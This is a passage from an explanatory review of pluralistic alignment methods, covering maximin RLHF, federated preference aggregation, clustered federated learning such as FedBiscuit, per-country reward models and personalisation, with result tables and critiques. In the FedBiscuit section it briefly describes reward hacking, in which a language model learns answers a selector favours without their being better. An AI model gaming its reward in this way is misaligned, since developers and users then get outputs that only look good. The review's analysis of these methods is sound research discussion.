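where φ is a list of numbers that describes the question and answer, B is a matrix that turns them into K shared features, and w_u says how much weight group u puts on each feature. Everyone's comparisons help to train B, while only w_u is specific to the group. If both groups like short answers, for instance, the larger group's data can teach the model to recognise them. The weights can't be negative, so a taste for brevity and a taste for length need separate features.

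Sharing reduces how many comparisons a small group has to supply, but the group must still supply some, because no amount of data from other people could reveal its weights. The paper's error bound is therefore incomplete. It implies that every group's reward model improves with the size of the whole dataset, but it contains no term for the group's own data, so it would apply even to a group that had supplied no comparisons.

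*SharedRep-RLHF* also calculates how many comparisons are enough for a policy to come within ε of the best possible worst-group score. This number is the larger of two quantities. The first grows with 1/ε², as in ordinary RLHF. The second comes from having to identify the worst-served group, and it grows roughly with 1/Δ⁴, where Δ measures how clearly that group stands apart from the next one. Halving Δ raises the second quantity about sixteenfold. This many comparisons is sufficient but not necessary, and confusing two groups that are almost equally badly served may do little harm.

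The experiments compared the two methods on film reviews and school mathematics problems. In the mathematics test, the majority mostly wanted short solutions and the minority mostly wanted "Socratic" ones, which use guiding questions. Both groups also gave some weight to correctness. The table shows the minority's average score. A maximin policy trained on the true scoring rules, rather than estimates of them, reached 0.81 for reviews and 0.41 for mathematics.

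| Minority's share of the data | Reviews: maximin | Reviews: shared features | Mathematics: maximin | Mathematics: shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The paper's headline gain of up to 20% in win rate comes from the mathematics test with a 5% minority. In that test, the share of answers that beat the error-free policy's answers by the minority's standard rose from 4.9% to 25.3%. The separate reward models did better with minorities of 15% and 20%, which suggests that sharing hurts once a group has enough data of its own. The crossover point is uncertain because some of these differences probably reflect luck in individual training runs. Plain maximin scored 0.24 with a 1% minority but only 0.14 with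 a 5% minority, even though more data shouldn't hurt.

The worst-served group can be the majority. An additional test in the extended version of *SharedRep-RLHF* used chat answers, with a majority that cared mainly about harmlessness and a minority that cared only about helpfulness. The majority scored lower throughout. With a 1% minority, shared features raised the minority's score from −0.04 to 0.02 but lowered the majority's from −0.12 to −0.33, even though maximin training was supposed to help the majority.

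### Groups as federated clients

Maximin training can also work when each group keeps its comparisons local. The server sends the policy's answers to the groups, each group scores them, and the server combines the scores into one reward. Each declared group is a single client, regardless of its size.

A group needs a way to score answers that its members have never seen. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *PluralLLM*, trained a small model for this purpose on the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys, with each surveyed population as one client. The model receives some of a group's survey questions with the percentage who chose each option, and it predicts the percentages for other questions. They trained it with FedAvg on 60% of the groups and tested it on the other 40%. It matched the test groups' opinions about 4% better than a centrally trained model, and it converged after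 634 rounds instead of 1,180, which they describe as 46% faster. But each federated round included six local passes, so fewer rounds didn't necessarily mean less computation. FedAvg's weighting also gives groups with little data less influence on the model that later predicts their preferences.

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, then used this predictor to compare four ways of combining the scores. With N groups and a score r_g from each, the reward for an answer is

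- average: (r_1 + … + r_N) / N
- minimum: the lowest r_g
- maximum: the highest r_g
- adaptive: log[(exp(α_1 r_1) + … + exp(α_N r_N)) / N].

The weight α_g is larger for groups that have scored badly in the past. It is proportional to exp((1 − h_g) / 0.1), where h_g is group g's past score, and the weights add up to one. *APPA* (2026) keeps this rule and, after each round, sets h_g to 80% of its old value plus 20% of the group's latest average.

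The server uses the adaptive rule only while the groups' scores are unequal. For each question, it calculates the coefficient of variation (CoV), which is the standard deviation of the groups' scores divided by their mean. The fairness index is the average of 1 / (1 + CoV²) over all questions, and it equals one when all groups have identical scores. When this index is above a threshold, the server takes a plain average instead. The threshold was 0.9 in the 2025 comparison and is 0.99 in *APPA*.

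Both thresholds allow more inequality than they seem to. With two groups, scores of 0.8 and 0.4 on every question give an index of 0.9. With 50 groups, if 49 score 0.8 and one scores 0.5, the index is 0.997, so even *APPA* would stop giving the lower-scoring group extra weight.

### Three rules, three answers

The rules can disagree even in a simple case. Suppose the 80 and the 20 each act as one client and score three answers. Answer x is direct, z has one caveat, and y is full of caveats. The 80 have averaged 0.60 in the past and the 20 have averaged 0.52, which gives them adaptive weights of 0.31 and 0.69. The highest value in each of the last three columns is in bold.

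| Answer | Score from the 80 | Score from the 20 | Average | Minimum | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1.00 | 0.30 | **0.650** | 0.30 | 0.260 |
| z | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.625 | 0.45 | **0.280** |
| y | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.525 | **0.50** | 0.274 |

Averaging selects x, because the 80 gain more from it than the 20 lose. The minimum selects y, although the 20 gain only 0.10 by moving from z to y while the 80 lose 0.30. The adaptive rule selects the compromise, z, but only because of the groups' past scores. If those scores were equal, it would select x, and if the gap between them were 0.12 instead of 0.08, it would select y.

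The adaptive rule therefore protects the worse-off group only through its weights. When the two groups have equal weights, the formula gives slightly higher scores to answers that please one group at the other's expense. An answer that scores 1 with one group and 0 with the other gets 0.281, while an answer that scores 0.5 with both gets 0.250.

### What the federated comparisons found

The 2025 comparison used a two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model, trained to predict how people in different countries would answer 2,554 survey questions. In one task the model ranked the answer options and earned points for each option in the right position, with more points for the higher positions. Perfect agreement with a country scored 1.

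| Rule | Average over countries | Worst-served country | Fairness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

The minimum rule did worst on the measure it is meant to improve, though the differences are small. A plausible reason is that Srewa and colleagues took the minimum separately for each question, while *MaxMin-RLHF* first averages each group's scores over many questions. Suppose two countries score 0.9 and 0.3 on one question, and 0.3 and 0.9 on another. Both average 0.6, but the minimum is 0.3 each time. A model that scores 0.4 for both countries on both questions would earn a higher reward from the minimum rule but serve both countries worse.

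The adaptive rule had the best average and the best fairness index, but it didn't do best for the worst-served country. The paper's discussion gives that country's score as 0.61, but the results table lists 0.61 as the average. In another task, where the model predicted the percentages themselves, the fairness index for two of the three scoring methods was at least 0.97 before this training began. That is above the threshold, so the adaptive rule should have acted as a plain average from the start, and its results are almost the same as the plain average's.

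*APPA* repeated the comparison with three models of 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. It reports much better results for the worst-served country in the ranking task. Each cell gives the average score across countries, followed by the worst-served country's score.

| Model | Average rule | Minimum rule | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.469, 0.359 | 0.475, 0.420 | 0.511, 0.461 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.526, 0.417 | 0.451, 0.431 | 0.536, 0.487 |
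| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.416, 0.353 | 0.422, 0.409 | 0.442, 0.429 |

The paper's claimed improvement of up to 28% is Gemma's rise from 0.359 to 0.461. Much of this rise made up for a loss earlier in training. The original Gemma model scored 0.434 with its worst-served country, but fine-tuning on the most common answer to each question, before any of the three rules was applied, lowered that to 0.329. Training with the average rule then recovered less than a third of the loss, while *APPA* recovered all of it and a little more.

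The advantage was much smaller on OpinionQA, a survey dataset that divides Americans by attributes such as religion, income and party. The worst-served group's ranking score was 0.006 to 0.020 higher under *APPA* than under averaging, and in two of the three models the minimum rule protected that group slightly better than *APPA* did. The same predictor supplied both the training rewards and the "correct" opinions for the test, so a model could score well by copying the predictor's mistakes about a group.

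### A large loss for a small gain

Critics of maximin object that it allows any loss to a large group for the slightest gain to a small one. Suppose one policy scores 0.90 with the group of 80 people and 0.50 with the group of 20, while another scores 0.51 with both. Maximin selects the second, although 80 people lose 0.39 each so that 20 people can gain 0.01 each.

The earlier example with x and y is less extreme, but the maximin policy still lowers the average match with people's choices. Compared with always giving x, its even mixture raises the match rate by 40 percentage points for the group of 20 and lowers it by 40 points for the group of 80, so the average over all 100 people falls from 74% to 50%.

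Some experiments show a similar trade-off. In *APPA*'s ranking test, replacing the average with the minimum lowered Llama's average score by 0.075 points and raised its worst-served country's score by 0.014. In the mathematics test with a 5% minority, shared features raised the minority's win rate by 20 points, but the extended version of *SharedRep-RLHF* reports that the majority's win rate fell from 30.4% to 9.5%. Weighted by group size, the average win rate fell by about 19 points. There was no such trade-off for Gemma, where the minimum rule improved both the average and the worst score, or in the film-review test, where shared features raised the average scores of both groups.

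A defender of maximin can answer that it is worse for a model to be nearly useless to somebody than to be slightly less polished for everyone else. This is a good reason to give badly served groups priority, but not absolute priority. A developer could set a minimum acceptable score, help any group below it, and maximise the average once every group has reached it. In the first example, a minimum of 0.50 would keep the policy that serves the 80 well. Somebody would have to choose the minimum, but maximin also involves a choice, because it treats any difference between groups as more important than the total.

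The objection is strongest when a single model isn't necessary. If the majority of 80 and the minority of 20 disagree only about caveats, two models could give each group what it wants, while a single half-and-half model would serve both poorly.

### Scores that are not comparable

Maximin training also requires identifying the worst-off group, which can't be done from comparisons between answers alone. Adding ten points to all of one group's scores leaves its Bradley–Terry predictions unchanged. This is harmless in a pooled reward model, but in maximin training it could make the worst-served group look like the best-served one.

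The earlier case of a mild majority and a near-certain minority shows how much this can matter. The majority of 80 prefer x by 0.62 points, and the minority of 20 prefer y by 4.60. Suppose the reference model gives both answers equally often and β is 0.1. The table shows how often the maximin policy gives x, depending on where each group's zero point lies.

| Zero point for each group | How often the policy gives x |
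|---|---|
| Its less preferred answer | 88% |
| Midway between the two answers | 50% |
| Its favourite answer | 12% |

All three versions fit the same comparisons exactly. The 80 seem badly off when zero is set at the less preferred answer, because they have so little to gain, but the 20 seem badly off when zero is set at the favourite, because they have so much to lose.

*SharedRep-RLHF* acknowledges that comparisons leave a constant undetermined for each group, and argues that its shared features restrict the scores enough to make them comparable. This gives the calculation a definite answer, but the zero point comes from the model's design rather than from anything people said about how well off they are. The same problem affects the paper's theorem that the worst-served group is the one whose own ideal policy spreads its answers most widely. Adding a constant to a group's scores can change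 which group is worst served without changing any group's ideal policy, so the theorem needs something else to fix the constant.

A developer could rescale the scores so that each group's least preferred answer counts as 0 and its favourite as 1. In the example, this again gives x half the time. Rescaling puts the groups on a common scale, but it treats a mild preference and a near-certain one as equally important. It therefore discards information about the intensity of preferences, which pooling was also criticised for losing.

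The federated methods score every group from 0 to 1 with the same formula, but that doesn't make the scores comparable across groups. One of *APPA*'s scores is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far the model's predicted percentages are from the group's. On a question with two options, an evenly split country can't score below 0.69, however bad the prediction, while a unanimous country can score 0. A low score may therefore mean that people in a country largely agree with each other, not that the model serves them worse than others.

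Because the groups calculate their own scores, the server also can't easily tell whether a group reporting a low score is being honest. Suppose two groups have equal histories, and one starts reporting scores that are 0.08 too low. Once its history reflects this, its weight under the adaptive rule rises from 50% to 69%.

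## One model for each group of clients

Clustered federated learning sorts clients into groups according to their data and trains one model for each group. This avoids two problems caused by making everyone share one model. A group gains nothing by exaggerating how badly it fares, because its reports don't affect anyone else's answers, and nobody has to compare one group's scores with another's.

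### Why opposite labels should not be averaged

FedAvg assumes that one set of parameters can fit every client's data. *Clustered Federated Learning* (Sattler, Müller and Samek, 2019) points out that it can't when clients give opposite labels to the same input. Its example is a model that predicts which faces people find attractive. If half the clients like glasses and the other half dislike them, no single model can predict both halves' opinions of people who wear glasses, even if it is larger or trained on more data.

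Training a separate model for every person would also avoid the conflict, but most people supply too few comparisons for that. A group model lets people with similar tastes share their data, a benefit that Ghosh, Yin and colleagues (2020) call "strength in numbers" in *An Efficient Framework for Clustered Federated Learning*. If each of the 20 people who dislike direct answers makes five comparisons between x and y, an estimate from one person's comparisons would typically be off by 13 percentage points, while an estimate from the group's 100 comparisons would be off by three.

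The cost is that a separate group model loses the benefit of the majority's data on everything the groups agree about.

### How clients sort themselves

Ghosh and colleagues' method, the Iterative Federated Clustering Algorithm (IFCA), starts with K different models, where the developer chooses K. It then repeats four steps:

1. The server sends all K models to a random sample of clients.
2. Each client calculates every model's average training penalty, or loss, on its own data and picks the model with the lowest loss.
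3. The client trains that model for a few steps on its own data and sends it back, along with a note of which model it picked.
4. For each of the K models, the server averages the versions returned by the clients that picked it.

The sorting can begin before the models predict well. Suppose one model predicts that x beats y 60% of the time and another predicts 50%. Each of the 20 clients who chose y in nine of ten comparisons has a loss of 0.88 with the first model and 0.69 with the second, so it picks the second. Each of the 80 who chose x nine times has a loss of 0.55 with the first and 0.69 with the second, so it picks the first. Training then moves the two models further apart, which makes the choice clearer in the next round.

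*MaxMin-RLHF* sorts annotators in much the same way, but its developer needs a record of who made each comparison. In IFCA, clients sort themselves and don't share their comparisons. The server still learns which model each client picked, and therefore which people have similar tastes.

The size of the majority no longer directly affects the minority's model. Once the 20 have a cluster to themselves, their model would be the same with 80 other people or 8,000. Unlike FedAvg, IFCA also gives every client in a cluster equal weight.

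Ghosh and colleagues prove that IFCA converges quickly if, among other conditions, the starting models are close to the right ones. In their image-recognition experiments, where they created the clusters artificially, IFCA beat the alternatives by 5% to 8%.

The sorting can also go wrong. Isaksson, Listo Zec and colleagues (2022) found in *Adaptive Expert Models for Personalization in Federated Learning* that only one or a few of IFCA's models converged in their image-recognition tests. A model that receives more updates early on becomes better at the task in general, so more clients pick it and it improves further. The 20 could therefore pick the majority's model because it recognises good answers better, even though it is wrong about caveats. Isaksson and colleagues had clients sometimes pick a model at random, which gave the less-used models a chance to improve.

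### Splitting clients by the direction of their updates

Sattler and colleagues begin with a single model and divide the clients only if that model can't suit them all. The server runs ordinary federated learning until the average update is close to zero. Each client's own update will also be close to zero if the clients' tastes are compatible, but if their tastes conflict, the individual updates will still be large and will cancel out in the average.

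In the running example, the single model settles on the pooled rate of 74%. The updates from the 80 push it up with a strength of 0.16, the gap between that rate and their own, and the updates from the 20 push it down with a strength of 0.64. Each member of the minority pushes four times as hard, but the majority has four times as many members:

0.8 × 0.16 = 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.128.

The server can identify the two groups from the directions of their updates. It calculates the cosine similarity between each pair of clients' updates, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It then splits the clients into two groups so that the highest similarity between any two clients in different groups is as low as possible. Each group continues training separately, and the server splits a group again if its clients still send large, opposing updates.

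Unlike IFCA, this method doesn't require the developer to choose the number of groups, although someone still has to decide how large an update must be to justify a split. It is also less likely to separate people only because they ask about different subjects. Sattler and colleagues gave one client only the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and another only 5 to 9. Both clients' updates shrank towards zero, because a single model could learn all ten digits. When the two clients labelled the same digits differently, their updates stayed large.

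In further tests, they divided 20 clients into four clusters and swapped two labels in each, for example by marking every 1 as a 7. The method separated the clusters correctly with 20 images per client for handwritten digits, but needed about 500 for colour photographs. These disagreements were much more clear-cut than differences in taste, because each client swapped its labels every time.

The server keeps the model from before each split. A new client can therefore start with the general model and move to more specialised ones by comparing its updates with those of the two groups at each split. Sattler and colleagues argue that clustering can never do worse than ordinary federated learning, because the developer can go back to the earlier model if performance drops after a split. This is only true for a small group if the developer checks that group's performance separately, because an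 average could hide the drop.

Sabotage can also produce opposing updates, and the method can't distinguish it from sincere disagreement. Splitting is a reasonable response to both because it protects other clients from a saboteur's data and gives sincere dissenters a model that suits them.

### How FedBiscuit works

Wu and colleagues' method, FedBiscuit, applies clustering to preference data. It trains binary selectors instead of reward models. A selector takes a question and two answers and outputs A or B, which requires less computation than scoring each answer. Clients train the selector on every pair in both orders, so it can't succeed by favouring whichever answer comes first.

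The procedure has six steps:

1. **Warm-up.** The server trains each selector in turn, for 50 rounds, on random samples of clients. The samples differ, so the selectors end up slightly different from one another.
2. **Grouping.** Every client tests all the selectors on comparisons that it has held back from training, and sends the losses to the server. The server assigns each client to the selector with the lowest loss.
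3. **Balancing.** The server caps the largest cluster and moves the surplus clients to their next-best selectors. It repeats this until the numbers of clients in any two clusters differ by at most one.
4. **Training.** Sampled clients train their assigned selectors, and the server averages the results within each cluster. It repeats the grouping and balancing steps every 50 rounds in the summary experiment and every 100 in the question experiment.
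5. **Voting.** A language model on the server writes pairs of answers to a stock of questions. Every selector votes on each pair, and the majority decides which answer gets the label "preferred". An odd number of selectors prevents ties.
6. **Final training.** The server uses these labels to train one language model with DPO.

The selectors share a single base model and differ only in their LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters. Additional groups therefore take fairly little storage, but the server has to send every selector to every client whenever it regroups the clients.

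Wu and colleagues make the clusters equal in size because, when clients choose freely, some selectors get many clients and others get few or none. A selector left untrained would still have a vote in the fifth step. Isaksson and colleagues' results suggest this worry is realistic, but the remedy assumes that every taste should have the same number of clients.

### What equal clusters do to the 20

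Dividing 100 people as equally as possible into three clusters gives clusters of 33, 33 and 34. Even if the grouping step puts all 20 minority members together, they make up only about 60% of their cluster. In a cluster of 33, the balancing step fills the other 13 places with members of the majority, who prefer x. The cluster's combined rate for x is then 42%, so its selector votes for y, but only narrowly.

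The other two selectors vote for x, so x wins two to one. The final language model learns to give x, just as it would have with a single selector trained on everyone. The labels also don't record that the selectors disagreed.

More clusters wouldn't help the 20. With five, they could fill one exactly, and its selector would represent them almost perfectly, but they would lose by four votes to one. Grouping similar people together can even work against a larger minority. A group of 49 would fill one of three clusters and have 16 members in another, where 17 people disagree with them, so it would lose two to one. With three clusters, the 20 can have some influence on other questions. If the other two clusters disagree about humour, for instance, the selector that the 20 helped to train has the deciding vote.

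The result would be very different if each cluster had its own language model. The table shows how often the system's answer matches people's choices, assuming every model always gives the answer its selector or label favours.

| System | The 67 in the other clusters | The 13 placed with the minority | The 20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One selector, one model | 90% | 90% | 10% | 74% |
| Three equal clusters, one model chosen by vote | 90% | 90% | 10% | 74% |
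| Three equal clusters, one model each | 90% | 10% | 90% | 80% |
| Clusters of 80 and 20, one model each | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Forced balancing does the most harm in the third row, where 13 people get a model that suits other people. A developer could avoid this by training on equal clusters but letting each person use the finished model that best fits their choices. The 13 would then switch to another model, and everyone's match rate would be 90%.

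### Training by group and serving by group

The second and third rows use the same clusters and differ only in whether the developer uses them just to train the system or also to decide which answers people receive. IFCA and the method of Sattler and colleagues do both, so members of a cluster use the model they trained. FedBiscuit trains by group but serves everyone the same model. *APPA* and the earlier comparison by Srewa and colleagues belong with FedBiscuit, because the server combines the groups' scores to train one policy.

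Training by group can still be useful when everyone gets the same model, because it gives the developer a separate estimate of what each group wants, which maximin training requires. But protection for a minority depends on how the developer combines those estimates. FedBiscuit combines them by majority vote, so a group outnumbered in most clusters has no protection on questions where those clusters agree.

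Wu and colleagues wanted a model that reflects clients' common preferences, and protecting minorities was not their main aim. They use several selectors partly to prevent reward hacking, in which a language model learns to produce answers that a reward model or selector favors but that are no better. Three selectors are presumably harder to exploit than one. This is a sensible use of clustering, but it makes FedBiscuit a poor example of a system that gives each preference group its own model.

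### What the FedBiscuit experiments measured

The first experiment used 92,858 comparisons of Reddit summaries by 53 annotators, with each annotator as a client. The least active annotator made one comparison and the most active made 12,985. Equal clusters of 17 or 18 annotators could therefore hold very different amounts of data. An annotator with only one comparison also can't have separate data for training and for choosing a selector.

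The table shows the summaries' win rates against human-written ones, as judged by Auto-J. Without this training, Gemma-2B's summaries won 67.27% of the comparisons and LLaMA-2-7B's won 76.79%.

| Selector | Gemma-2B, one selector | Gemma-2B, three selectors | LLaMA-2-7B, one selector | LLaMA-2-7B, three selectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 86.69% | 78.45% | 89.63% | 83.29% |
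| Gemma, 2 billion | 77.34% | 83.81% | 86.22% | 91.32% |
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion | 82.56% | 81.90% | 91.87% | 90.84% |

Clustering lowered the win rate by about eight points in one case and raised it by more than six in another. Wu and colleagues say a single selector did better because the annotators had tried to reach a consensus, which left little disagreement for clustering to handle. This may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't account for the gains with the Gemma selector, which learned from the same annotators.

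The amount of training may also matter. Every version had 500 rounds with five clients in each, or 2,500 client updates. A single selector received all of them, while three selectors received about 830 each and five received 500 each. Five selectors did worse than three in every summary test, which could be because each had too little training. Larger selectors did not always do better either. For Gemma-2B, the smallest selector gave the best result, and a Qwen-2 selector three times as large reached only 82.45%. The win rate therefore seems a poor guide to how well a selector has learned the annotators' preferences.

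The second experiment used answers to questions on Reddit and 200 simulated clients. The researchers divided 260,814 comparisons among the clients by topic, so one client might have many cooking questions and another many legal ones. The preferred answer in each pair was the one with more likes, so each label combined the opinions of many users, and no client represented an individual's taste. Different communities may well like different kinds of answer, but the clusters could also reflect only subject matter.

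In the test with the highest win rates against GPT-4, three selectors raised LLaMA-2-7B's win rate from 5.25% to 5.63% but lowered Gemma-2B's from 4.58% to 4.03%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so neither difference is convincing.

Neither experiment measured whether a minority benefited, because automated judges, not clients, scored the final answers. A better test would hold back some of each client's comparisons and report the selectors' accuracy for every group, much as Gopinadh and colleagues did in their simulation. Kim and colleagues later measured accuracy for clients with known, opposing tastes and found that FedBiscuit's clusters were less accurate than a single shared model that each client had adapted.

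### One reward model for each country

Group models don't require federated learning. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) studied a setting in which the developer holds all the comparisons and the groups are declared in advance. They used the PRISM data to train a reward model for each of seven countries: Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. They left out the United States and the United Kingdom, which they regard as representing majority opinion.

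Each country's model starts as a copy of a "global" reward model already trained on a broad set of preferences. This addresses one weakness of separate group models, because the model doesn't have to learn what a competent answer looks like from a country's small dataset. The method, SCPO, then changes how the country's own comparisons count.

The first change is to filter out comparisons in which the global model already favours the answer that the participant chose, since these teach the country's model little that is new. In the default version, this removes between half and two-thirds of the data. The second change is to give each remaining comparison a weight of

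min(e^(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), 1),

where r is the global model's score. A participant who picks an answer that the global model scores one point lower gets a weight of 0.37. If the gap is three points, the weight is only 0.05.

In the running example, the pooled model puts x ahead by 1.05 points. If it served as the global model, SCPO would discard every comparison that x won and give a weight of 0.35 to every one that y won. This weight falls as the majority's preference for x gets stronger.

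Oh and colleagues give two reasons for this. Strong disagreement with a broad consensus is more likely to be a mistake, and a country's model shouldn't learn extreme or harmful preferences just because some participants expressed them. The concern about mistakes is well founded, because filtering selects for them. If everybody in a country shared the global taste but made mistakes in 10% of their choices, filtering would discard the 90% that reflect what people want and train the model on the mistakes.

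The table shows average accuracy across the seven countries when the global model was a small one from the OpenAssistant project. The last column covers only the comparisons in which a country's participants disagreed with the global model.

| Training on the country's data | All comparisons | Disagreements with the global model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 0%, by definition |
| All comparisons, equal weights | 62.1% | 27.4% |
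| Filtering only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Weighting only | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Filtering and weighting | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| Filtering and weighting, tuned settings | 63.4% | 28.7% |

Filtering alone made the model contradict the global model so often that its overall accuracy fell below 50%. Combining the two changes worked better. Oh and colleagues claim a gain of up to seven points. That figure is for Mexico, where accuracy rose from 60.9% with ordinary training to 67.7%. The average gain was between 0.6 and 1.3 points.

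They don't think a high score in the last column is necessarily good, because it could mean the model has become biased. That is reasonable if most strong disagreements are mistakes or harmful. But these are also the comparisons in which a minority's wishes could differ from the majority's, and the tuned version got only 28.7% of them right. The untuned version seems better for a minority, since it got 40.6% right and lost less than one point of overall accuracy.

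The weights measure only distance from the global model, so they can't be used to identify which disagreements are genuine. A view that a community holds firmly can receive the same small weight as a careless click. Asking the same participants again would better distinguish the two.

The evidence for SCPO is also fairly thin. A country needed slightly more than 20 participants to qualify, and the researchers kept 15% of participants for testing, so some countries' results may depend on three or four people. With a larger global model, Tülu 3, the advantage almost disappeared. Weighting alone scored 63.0%, compared with 62.9% for ordinary training, and filtering and weighting together scored 61.4%.

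A separate test compared the reward models' scores with national survey results. Average similarity rose from 83.0% for the global model to 89.7% for SCPO. Oh and colleagues tested only Chile, Australia, Mexico and Canada. They excluded New Zealand and Israel because ordinary training had done better there. They also didn't report how ordinary training performed on the surveys, so most of the gain could come simply from using the countries' data. These tests cover only reward models, and we don't yet know whether people in each country would prefer a language model trained with them.

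A reward model for each country still pools the preferences of everyone in that country, so it doesn't help the 20 if they are spread evenly across countries. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that grouping people by nation can hide minorities within each group. All their training data is in English, so the models for Chile, Mexico and Israel also include no feedback from people who would use a chat system only in Spanish or Hebrew.

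## One shared starting model adapted to each person

Even a model trained only for the 20 people who dislike direct answers averages over those 20. Gârbacea argues that developers should fit language models to individuals instead. To do this, a developer can still train one model on everyone's data as a starting point, then adjust a copy for each person using that person's own comparisons. The shared model doesn't have to suit anybody as it stands, provided it is easy to adapt.

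### Why the person and not the group

Averaging people's preferences works less well when they differ on more traits. In Gârbacea's example, 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer caveats, and she points out that one person can be in the minority on formality, detail and style at once. If people split 60 to 40 on each of three traits, independently, only 22% share the majority's preference on all three, so a model that follows the majority on every trait gets at least one wrong for the other 78%.

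Training a separate model for each preference group quickly becomes impractical. Three preferences with two options each produce eight possible groups, and ten produce 1,024, so a developer would soon have too few people in each group to train on. Real preferences are probably correlated, which would leave fewer groups that matter, but some users may not fit into any one of them.

Gârbacea adds that people want different things in different situations. Someone making an urgent decision may want a different answer from someone idly exploring the same topic. This counts against both fixed group labels and fixed personal profiles. She replies that some tastes, such as communication style, are fairly stable, and that systems should treat them differently from passing needs.

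She describes personalisation as a Pareto improvement, meaning that people with unusual tastes gain and nobody loses. If she is right, personalisation avoids the main difficulty of maximin training, where helping the minority often harms the majority. But she cites only an average gain of 15% to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark with tasks such as personalised text generation. An average gain can't show that nobody loses or that people with rare tastes gain.

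She also appeals to Arrow's theorem, which states that no rule for combining people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. She acknowledges that the theorem doesn't apply directly to reward models, and uses it to make the looser point that every way of combining preferences involves a value judgement. That point is fair, but it also applies to her own proposal, because somebody has to decide which preferences a system may follow.

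### Limits on personalisation

Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", in which tone, length, format and technical level can vary freely because they mainly affect the user. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and content that could harm other people should stay the same for everyone. She would allow personalisation on value-laden and sensitive topics only with safeguards such as transparency and user control.

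These limits address much of the case for a single public standard, because an auditor could still check that the system refuses to help anyone forge a prescription, whatever tone it uses. The limits are less helpful to a minority whose distinctive preferences concern religion or politics, because those preferences fall into the middle category, where the rules are least clear.

Personalisation also creates risks. A system that knows which arguments persuade someone can manipulate them more effectively, and one that always satisfies their current views may discourage them from changing their mind. Gârbacea replies that pooled models influence people too, citing a finding that essays which stayed neutral on contested questions became nearly 70% more common after prolonged use of language models. This shows that pooling isn't harmless, but a shared model can't exploit one person's weaknesses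 as precisely as a model built around them.

The cost of adapting a model to each person seems a weaker objection than it used to be. Gârbacea mentions S-LoRA, a system that serves thousands of small adapters from a single graphics processor, so a company wouldn't need a full copy of the model for every user. It would still need enough feedback from each user.

### From user profiles to adaptable starting models

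Earlier personalised reward models needed all the comparisons in one place. Variational preference learning (VPL), from 2024, converts a person's past comparisons into a short list of numbers (a latent user variable) and feeds it to a shared reward model along with the question and answer. PAL, from 2025, describes each person as a mixture of prototypes, so someone's taste might be 70% like one typical user's and 30% like another's. A successor, *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), estimates a probability distribution for each new person from a few comparisons and uses it to set that person's weights.

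Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, train the starting point specifically for adaptation. Person i's reward for an answer is

r_i = w_i1 φ_1 + w_i2 φ_2,

where φ_1 and φ_2 are scoring functions that everyone shares, and the two weights belong to that person. Training repeatedly rehearses what will happen when a new user arrives:

1. The algorithm copies the shared starting weights and adjusts them using a tenth of one person's comparisons.
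2. It tests the adjusted weights on that person's other comparisons.
3. It changes the shared starting weights and scoring functions to reduce the errors that remained after the adjustment.

The third step gives more influence to people for whom the model's errors remained large. The algorithm evaluates the starting weights only after adjusting them for each person, so weights that are poor for everyone before adjustment can still count as good.

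### A model that starts at chance

Kim and colleagues found that ordinary FedAvg can produce an adaptable starting point without such rehearsal. They simulated 40 people in four groups and had GPT-4o-mini write pairs of answers to about 52,000 prompts. Half the pairs contrasted an elementary answer with a PhD-level one, and half contrasted a humorous answer with a sober one. Each simulated person judged 650 pairs of each kind.

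The reward model was Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, and training changed only its LoRA adapters. In each of 200 rounds, five people's devices trained copies for 30 steps and the server averaged the results. Each person then adapted the final model to their own comparisons. The table shows average accuracy with ten people in each group.

| Starting model | Before adaptation | After ten local steps |
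|---|---|---|
| One centralised model trained on all comparisons | 50.45% | 52.15% |
| A centralised model for each true group | 92.20% | 91.45% |
| One FedAvg model | 50.40% | 93.45% |

The FedAvg model started at chance accuracy and overtook the group models within ten steps. Its final lead of two points is modest for a test with 2,000 comparisons, and the group models were over 90% accurate before any adaptation. The result suggests that people who can adapt a model don't need one made for their group, but not that a correct group model serves them badly.

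The comparison also mixes two differences, because the group models were centralised as well as separate, and centralised training did badly even with a single model. *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models* (Kim, 2026), a dissertation by the study's lead author, provides a fairer test. It used federated learning to train a separate model for each true group, with rounds divided according to group size. These models also started ahead of the single FedAvg model, which still overtook them after a little local adaptation.

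### Why opposed preferences can cancel

Kim and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing between recognizing a kind of answer and preferring it. Every copy of the model must learn to tell an elementary answer from a PhD-level one, whichever its user prefers, so averaging the copies reinforces this ability. But the copies differ in which kind of answer they score higher, and averaging cancels these opposite adjustments.

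As a simplified example, suppose each trained copy gives elementary answers either a ten-point lead or a ten-point deficit. With 20 people on each side, the average lead is zero. With 30 on one side and 10 on the other, the average is a five-point lead for the majority's preference. Averaging a network's parameters isn't the same as averaging its scores, but the idea is similar.

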